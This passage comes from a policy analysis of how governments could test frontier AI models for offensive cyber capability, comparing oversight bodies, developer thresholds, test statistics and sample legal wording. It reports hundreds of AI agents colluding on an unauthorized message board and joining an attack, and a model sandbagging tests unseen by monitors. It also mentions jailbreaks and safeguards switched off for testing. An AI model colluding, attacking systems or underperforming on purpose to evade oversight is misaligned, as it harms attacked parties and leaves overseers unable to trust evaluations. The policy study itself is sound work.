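The proposal also asks NIST, the government's standards agency, to publish criteria for trusted partners after consulting the NSA and the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA. Federal agencies would still make the final decision, as they do in FedRAMP, a program in which outside assessors examine cloud services before agencies authorize them.

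The proposal is sensible, but the assessors would be more independent of the AI companies than of the government. The centers work for the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, and a center that embarrassed the agency might worry about its next contract. Requiring assessors to send any disagreement to Congress would help. The federation accepts that assessors would add time and cost, and 30 days is already short. The assessors could save much of that time by checking the benchmark before any model arrives, then reviewing only close or disputed results.

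### The NSA or a civilian agency

Rep. Lori Trahan, who co-sponsored the FRONTIER Act, argues that oversight of AI belongs in a civilian agency "where it can be seen and questioned". CAISI, part of the Commerce Department, is the obvious candidate. Anthropic and OpenAI have been giving it models to test before release since 2024, according to the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank. The institute favors having developers give CAISI models with important new capabilities a few weeks before launch, which would need no new law.

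The NSA knows more about how governments attack computer networks and can use classified knowledge in its tests. It also has a conflict of interest, because an intelligence agency may want to use the flaws a new model finds. This is a reason to let another agency decide who gets early access, whether software makers hear about the flaws, and what else happens after the test, even if the NSA would judge a model's skill accurately.

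### Four other arrangements

**The UK AI Security Institute** (AISI) is part of the British government, which funds it, and developers give it access through voluntary agreements. That access can be extensive. For example, OpenAI disabled its cyber safeguards for the Zero Energy tests. AISI published the results, and it also published what happened when its own tests led agents to target real people. However, AISI cannot stop a release, and a developer that dislikes its findings can refuse to provide the next model, which gives AISI some reason to be tactful. Reporting that a model is very good at hacking does little to show AISI's independence, because the developer can use the finding as advertising. Findings about weak safeguards are less welcome to developers, and AISI did report its jailbreak of GPT-5.5.

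The European Commission, whose AI Office oversees general-purpose models, gained enforcement powers over them on August 2, 2026. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, it can evaluate a model to check compliance or investigate systemic risk, and can appoint independent experts to do so. It can demand access through the model's API or other technical means, including source code. If a developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the market, and the developer can challenge such decisions in the EU's courts. Officials must protect trade secrets, so the public may not see the full results.

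These powers are much stronger than AISI's, but developers do not need the Commission's approval before they release a model, so an investigation may begin after customers have started using it. Having the right to demand access also doesn't give the Commission the skill to draw out what a model can do, a skill AISI has spent years developing.

Developers that test their own models have the most access, because they can test every checkpoint, remove the safeguards and fine-tune the weights. They also pay for the tests, choose what to publish and decide what the results mean, unless a law gives someone else that power. This creates a conflict of interest, as it did when Anthropic assessed the Fable 5 bypass, but developers' findings aren't always reassuring. For example, OpenAI rated its own GPT-6 Astra as Critical.

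In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six METR employees now had access similar to that of its own staff. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in METR's reports but cannot veto them. In November, OpenAI reached agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each limited to a set scope. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. METR has said that it does not take payment from AI companies for evaluations, although it has accepted free access and computing credits. Commercial testers such as Irregular presumably charge their clients.

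This kind of access lets evaluators study things that no benchmark covers. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI invited the nonprofits METR and Redwood Research to investigate. They examined about 1,300 records of what the agents had done and found that roughly 1,200 agents had coordinated on an unauthorized message board. About 700 of those agents joined the attack. The two nonprofits published their findings on August 26, the same day as OpenAI's own 37-page report, as Protect Democracy recounts.

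Evaluators with good access can also reach conclusions that the developer won't like. In its October review of Anthropic's risk report, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was probably low, but called the report "far from adequate" for ruling out misalignment with confidence. The public version of the review omits some of the examples behind METR's view of Anthropic's monitoring, so readers have to trust METR on those points, much as they would a cleared assessor of a classified benchmark. The review was about misalignment, but the same access would suit cyber testing. The main weakness of this access is that the developer grants it and can presumably end it.

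| Arrangement | Tester's access | Who pays | Who can publish | Who can overrule the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | Voluntary, for up to 30 days; reportedly closed models only | US government | US government | No known outside appeal; the NSA director decides |
| Federation of American Scientists' proposal | Cleared assessors check the government's process | US government | Partner criteria public, benchmark classified | Federal agencies |
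| UK AISI | By agreement, sometimes with safeguards off | British government | AISI | Nobody formally, but the developer can release anyway |
| EU AI Office | Can demand access, including source code | Public funds | Commission, within limits on trade secrets | EU courts |
| Developer's own tests | Complete | Developer | Developer | Developer's management, or a regulator with separate powers |
| Embedded outside evaluators | Similar to staff, within an agreed scope | Donors in METR's case; clients for commercial testers | Evaluator, with some redactions | Nobody formally, but the developer can release anyway |

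A government could combine several of these, using legal powers to secure access and independent testers to check its conclusions. The American framework may make that harder. Protect Democracy describes the 30-day window as exclusive, meaning that a developer would not give the model to any other organization until the window ended. In October, Conner listed as an open question whether the framework bars developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, AISI would have to wait, perhaps until a few days before launch. A company's own evaluators might also lose access, since the framework reportedly limits employees' use of a model during the review. An exception for both groups would let officials compare results while they still had time to act on a disagreement.

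## From uncertain evidence to a legal finding

A legal duty either applies to a developer or doesn't, even though test results come in degrees. AI companies have had the most practice at turning such results into categories, because they have been sorting their own models by danger since 2023. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research center GovAI, describes the companies' frameworks as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act.

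### The developers' thresholds

The table compares the cyber thresholds in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

| Level | Wording | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: High | The model "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", including by automating either "end-to-end cyber operations against reasonably hardened targets" or "the discovery and exploitation of operationally relevant vulnerabilities" | Safeguards against misuse before outside release, and tighter security |
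| OpenAI: Critical | With tools but no human intervention, the model develops working exploits for unknown flaws of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems"; or, given only a general goal, it carries out "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" | Safeguards during development too; a halt to development until OpenAI has specified them |
| Google DeepMind: Cyber uplift level 1 | The model gives "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks" to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale" | Stronger protection of the weights, and a written safety case before outside release |
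| Anthropic | No cyber threshold in this policy | – |

OpenAI's thresholds describe tasks that testers can try to set for a model, but a court would struggle with the terms "reasonably hardened", "operationally relevant" and "many". Google DeepMind's threshold describes a quantity of harm, so applying it requires an estimate of what attackers would do with the model.

Google DeepMind avoids the problem of a moving baseline by measuring a model's added harm against a world without generative AI. A competitor's release therefore can't change whether the model has reached the level. The company does consider what other public models can do when it decides whether a release is acceptable.

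The four thresholds in Anthropic's policy cover known chemical and biological weapons, new ones, sabotage by AI systems, and automated research. The policy uses "catastrophic" only for dangers such as existential threats. Anthropic deals with cyber offence in a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, which it published to comply with SB 53.

OpenAI also keeps a separate document for legal compliance, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. It uses California's thresholds of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, far below the thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars that OpenAI's main framework covers. It has three cyber tiers, and the upper two largely repeat the main framework's High and Critical levels.

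To decide whether a model has reached a level, OpenAI first runs automated tests with pass marks set in advance. An internal group of senior staff reviews the results and can find that the model has or hasn't reached the level, or ask for more evidence, such as testing by outside experts. The company's leadership can reject the group's recommendations. OpenAI says some of its tests can help show that a model hasn't reached a level, but can't show that it has. This is hard to reconcile with its view, in the same document, that one round of testing gives only a lower bound on what a model can do.

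Google DeepMind sets "alert thresholds" meant to warn it before a model reaches the critical level. If a model triggers an alert but still seems far from that level, the company may move the threshold.

Outside reviewers have criticized both systems. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a newsletter article, criticizes the company for relying on its own judgement with limited outside accountability. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a 2025 critique, says that OpenAI's sections on safeguards generally don't state a level of assurance. Both companies also don't state how confident they must be that a model is below a threshold.

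### When a developer can't rule a level out

OpenAI has repeatedly acted before it was sure. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that GPT-5 scored 27% on a set of hacking puzzles in August 2025 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. OpenAI then began planning as though each new model could reach High. In February 2026, it released the first model it treated as High.

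In the next case, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. The company came to this conclusion on the night of August 6, 2026, and announced it in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, dated the next day. It restricted the model's network access, monitored all its work as an agent and paused internal uses that didn't meet the new security rules. The finding that Astra was Critical came 25 days later, and OpenAI released the model to the public two days after that.

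Acting early made sense because those 25 days of development would otherwise have gone ahead under weaker controls, but it also took time and computing power. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in some training, a longer delay to its largest planned run, and monitoring that used about 20% as much computing as the work it monitored. The Hugging Face break-in caused part of this, so the figures overstate the effect of the Astra decision alone.

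OpenAI's framework required the company to halt development until it had specified safeguards good enough for a Critical model. In August OpenAI halted some work and continued the rest under stricter controls, presumably because it thought those controls were good enough. A company can interpret its own policy that way. If the same requirement were in a law, the company's lawyers and the regulator's would probably argue in court about what it meant.

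Anthropic faced similar doubt in February 2026. It decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the company's threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult" (Anthropic, 2026). It still published a report on the model's sabotage risk, as it would have had to do if the model had reached the threshold.

Taken literally, a legal standard of "cannot rule out" would cover every model, because no number of failed attempts can prove that a model's success rate is zero. A usable rule has to specify how much remaining doubt is too much, and that depends on how harmful it would be to wrongly class a model as dangerous or as safe.

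### What a passed test is worth

Suppose that 20% of the models that come up for review are dangerous. A test catches 80% of the dangerous ones and clears 95% of the safe ones. Out of 1,000 models, 200 are dangerous, and 40 of those pass. Of the 800 safe models, 760 pass. The chance that a model is dangerous after it has passed is therefore

40 / (40 + 760) = 5%.

Now let a missed danger cost R times as much as a false alarm, which here means restricting a safe model. If p is the chance that the model is dangerous, releasing it has an expected cost of p × R, and restricting it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × 1. Restriction is the cheaper choice when

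p × R > 1 − p, or p > 1 / (R + 1).

With R at 30, the threshold is 1/31, or about 3.2%. A model that has passed is still above that threshold, at 5%, so officials should restrict it anyway.

In that case the test was pointless, because officials would have restricted the model without it. The initial 20% chance of danger is far above 3.2%, and they would also restrict the model after a failure, when the chance is 80%. Another drawback of the rule is that officials must restrict 760 safe models to stop the 40 dangerous ones that pass, or 19 safe models for every dangerous one.

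The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed | Chance of danger after a pass | Restrict above | Does a pass clear the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0% | 3.2% | No |
| 10% of models are dangerous | 2.3% | 3.2% | Yes |
| 50% of models are dangerous | 17.4% | 3.2% | No |
| Test catches 90% of dangerous models | 2.6% | 3.2% | Yes |
| Test catches 60% of dangerous models | 9.5% | 3.2% | No |
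| Test clears every safe model | 4.8% | 3.2% | No |
| A missed danger costs 10 times a false alarm | 5.0% | 9.1% | Yes |
| A missed danger costs 100 times a false alarm | 5.0% | 1.0% | No |

A pass would clear the model if the test caught more than about 87% of dangerous models, if fewer than about 14% of models were dangerous, or if missing a dangerous model were less than 19 times as harmful as a false alarm. Reducing the number of safe models wrongly flagged, even to zero, would not be enough on its own.

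Nobody knows any of these numbers. The 20% figure depends on which models count as comparable. It is surely too low for the successor to a model its developer has already rated Critical, and too high for a typical university project.

To measure the 80% detection rate, testers would need a set of models they already knew were dangerous. If they had ten and the test caught eight, the usual 95% interval for the true rate would run from about 44% to 97%. The chance of danger after a pass could then be from 0.7% to 13%, a range that includes the threshold. The detection rate may also fall as models improve. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, when told to, could deliberately do badly on a test without the company's monitors noticing.

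The cost ratio is partly a value judgement. It also depends on the remedy, because a month of extra testing harms a safe model's developer much less than a ban does.

If a second test had the same error rates as the first and its errors were independent, a model that passed both would have only a 1.1% chance of being dangerous. But two tests that use the same weak scaffold will tend to miss the same dangerous models, so passing the second adds little evidence that a model is safe.

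### Who has to prove what

Civil courts usually decide whether something is more likely than not. If an agency had to prove danger to that standard, it could restrict a model only when the chance of danger was above 50%. In the calculation above, that threshold is right only if both mistakes are equally harmful. The model that passed the test, with a 5% chance of being dangerous, would face no restrictions. If the developer instead had to prove that the chance was below 3.2%, the same model with the same test result would be restricted.

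Anthropic's policy puts the burden on developers, recommending that at each threshold they "make a strong argument" that their models won't make catastrophe significantly more likely. Anthropic acknowledges that companies may disagree about what counts as a good argument, and would like third parties to judge. Its *Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, 2026), which covers offensive cyber operations, proposes a similar approach for legislation. Developers would test their models, show how they had reduced the risks, publish the results and answer to an agency with power to act.

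It makes sense to have developers produce the evidence because they can test every checkpoint with the safeguards removed. But a small company could run out of money trying to prove that a capability is absent. A rebuttable presumption is a reasonable compromise. The result of a cheap test puts the burden of proof on the developer, and a more expensive test, described in advance, can lift it. The EU already does this with its compute threshold.

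### Building a definition

A first filter can be simple if it only triggers a short test. A compute threshold of 10²⁴ operations would cover GLM-5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, which the European and American thresholds miss. The filter also needs a second criterion for models trained specifically for security work, because that training takes so little computing.

In July 2024, the standards agency NIST published draft guidelines called *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. According to the Center for Data Innovation, they recommend judging risk by what a model can do rather than by computing power, but acknowledge that the link between a capability and harm can be unclear.

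METR wanted the September 2024 reporting rule to refer to these guidelines. It suggested that officials ask developers for four kinds of cyber results: the share of Cybench's puzzles solved, grouped by the fastest human solving time; accuracy at detecting vulnerabilities on the eyeballvul benchmark; the success rate of jailbreaks; and studies comparing people working with and without the model. METR expected newer tests to supplement or replace these.

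If a law refers to guidelines, an agency can update the tests without new legislation. But NIST wrote its guidelines as advice, and would have to make them more precise if companies faced penalties for failing to follow them. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, advises companies to describe each threat in detail, including the attacker, the techniques, the stages of the attack and the likely damage. An agency could choose test tasks the same way, starting with the stages where a model would help attackers most.

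OpenAI's framework is a good starting point for a legal testing requirement. It calls for testing a version of the model that almost never refuses, with the best scaffolds available and, if the company will release the weights, fine-tuning. A law would also have to specify how much money and time a developer must spend on testing, because otherwise the developer could comply with a brief attempt.

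**Graded duties.** Each duty can have its own probability threshold, because the harm from a false alarm depends on which duty it triggers. Suppose a missed danger is 1,000 times as harmful as a needless round of testing, 30 times as harmful as needlessly limiting some functions to verified users, and as harmful as a needless suspension. Testing is then justified when the chance of danger is above 0.1%, limited access above 3.2%, and suspension above 50%. The model that passed with a 5% chance of danger would face more tests and limited access but stay on the market.

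Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026, a pace no legislature could match. The Commerce Department could make thresholds public quickly through 0Y521, a temporary export-control category for items it wants to control before it has written a permanent entry. Mayer Brown suggests that Commerce could use the category to tell all developers which technical parameters concern the government, instead of writing to one company privately. A listing normally lasts a year, so officials would have to reconsider it. However, the category governs exports, and it wouldn't settle whether using a model over the internet counts as an export.

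### Sample wording

The following text is an illustration, not part of any law or bill. Its numbers are placeholders.

> 1. Before releasing a model, a developer must run the agency's screening test if the developer (a) used more than 10²⁴ operations to train the model, or (b) trained it mainly to find or exploit software flaws.
> 2. A model that reaches the published mark on the screening test is a *presumed cyber model*.
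> 3. It becomes a *confirmed cyber model* if, in the full test and without human direction, it (a) finds previously unknown flaws in at least 3 of 20 listed products and writes exploits that give control of the machine, or (b) gains administrator control of at least 2 of 5 test networks that have the protections listed in the annex.
> 4. In the full test, testers must switch off refusals and filters, use the best scaffold available to the public, and spend up to $100,000 on computing. If the developer plans to publish the weights, five engineers must first spend up to one month fine-tuning the model.
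> 5. The developer may rebut the presumption by having an approved tester, with no financial interest in the developer, run the full test. If the model meets neither part of paragraph 3, the presumption ends after 14 days unless the agency gives written reasons to keep it.
> 6. The developer of a presumed or confirmed cyber model must notify the agency, protect the weights and limit the tasks in paragraph 3 to verified users. A developer that plans to publish the weights must instead notify the agency and wait 60 days before publishing them.
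> 7. The agency may suspend a confirmed cyber model only if it shows that serious harm is more likely than not and that no lesser measure would prevent it. The developer may appeal to a court.
> 8. The agency must review the mark, the products and the networks every six months. Any item it does not renew within a year lapses.

The mark could be Claude Opus 4.5's score on AISI's 70 short tasks. Because that score is fixed, the mark would not rise as frontier models improve.

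The Astra models' median attacks on AISI's Zero Energy network cost $168 to $429. At that rate, the $100,000 budget covers only 9 to 23 attempts on each of the 25 targets. Nine failures on one product are still consistent with a success rate of up to 28%, so even the full test can support a decision but can't prove that a model lacks the capability.

### Three models under the sample definition

GPT-6 Astra, a closed frontier model, would almost certainly reach the mark and would probably pass the full test, but the public evidence doesn't quite meet paragraph 3. OpenAI's published examples involve a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, which may be only two of the listed products, and AISI's result comes from a single network. This evidence is also weak support for the word "many" in OpenAI's own threshold, though the company may have more evidence than it published.

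The presumption would require OpenAI to limit the most dangerous functions from the day of the screening result, which is roughly what it chose to do. It first gave advanced cyber access to a small group of testers, with wider access for defenders to follow. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so filters and monitoring would have to deal with the rest. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that these limits would block some legitimate defensive work, which is a drawback even when the finding is right.

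GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, should also be a presumed cyber model. Its predecessor, GLM-5.2, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 on the short tasks, and Z.ai used far more than 10²⁴ operations to train the base model that GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 share. But Z.ai might be able to rebut the presumption, because GLM-5.3's most alarming result, turning Firefox's published fixes into exploits, involved flaws that were already known. A month of fine-tuning may or may not close the gap, though CyberFactory's 28.5-point gain suggests it could.

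Lawmakers could add a third task, such as turning a new security fix into an exploit within a day. Criminals want this skill, but within a year the rule would probably cover most good coding models, including many that schools and hospitals need for their own defense.

The test with fine-tuning could take more than a month, but Z.ai planned to wait only two weeks before publishing the weights. Z.ai is also in China, so an American law could bind the American firms that host the model but couldn't stop the company from publishing it.

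The CyberFactory version of Qwen 3.5, a small specialised model, took perhaps a two-hundredth of 10²⁴ operations to fine-tune, but paragraph 1(b) covers it because its training was about software flaws. It beat GLM-5.2 on CyberGym. If that skill carried over to the short tasks, it would be a presumed cyber model, and the researchers would face a full test that might cost more than their whole project. Otherwise, they would have no further duties after spending a few hundred dollars. The 4-billion-parameter model that did well on multiple-choice questions would very likely fail the practical screening, so its developers would have no further duties either.

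The definition would fail in other cases. A company could improve a model's hacking by training it on general coding, with too little computing power to meet paragraph 1(a) and too broad a purpose to meet 1(b). A research model that never leaves the company would not be covered, because the duties are tied to release. A model that could break a trusted cipher might fail every listed task. The agency could ask developers to report any serious ability that the tasks don't cover, but it would again be relying on their judgement.

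### Objections

Some critics would call this too burdensome, since hundreds of models might exceed 10²⁴ operations. But most would need only the screening, and related models could share one full test, much as Anthropic suggests that a single risk analysis could cover a category of models. The Center for Data Innovation's worry about open-source projects is harder to answer, because contributors may work informally in several countries and nobody clearly owns the result. The duty could fall on whoever first publishes the weights, but that person may be a volunteer who doesn't have $100,000 for a full test. A public fund for these tests would help, and so would letting a government institute run them.

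A developer could also game the definition, and the safeguards described here would not catch every case. It could describe security training as coding practice. Countering this would probably require inspections of training data, with penalties for false statements. It could also train the model to score just below the threshold, though hidden tasks and fine-tuning make this harder. Finally, it could look for a lenient tester. To address this, lawmakers could borrow Anthropic's criteria for outside reviewers, who should have no financial interest in the company and shouldn't depend entirely on AI developers for their income.

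The objection about speed is the most serious. OpenAI placed new restrictions on Astra within days of getting new test results, while the Commerce Department spent a year on its 2024 cloud rule and never finished it. The presumption avoids some of the delay because it takes effect when a model reaches the mark, without an official decision. But the agency would still have to build five networks and replace them as models beat them. That could be slow, since AISI spent five months on Zero Energy alone.
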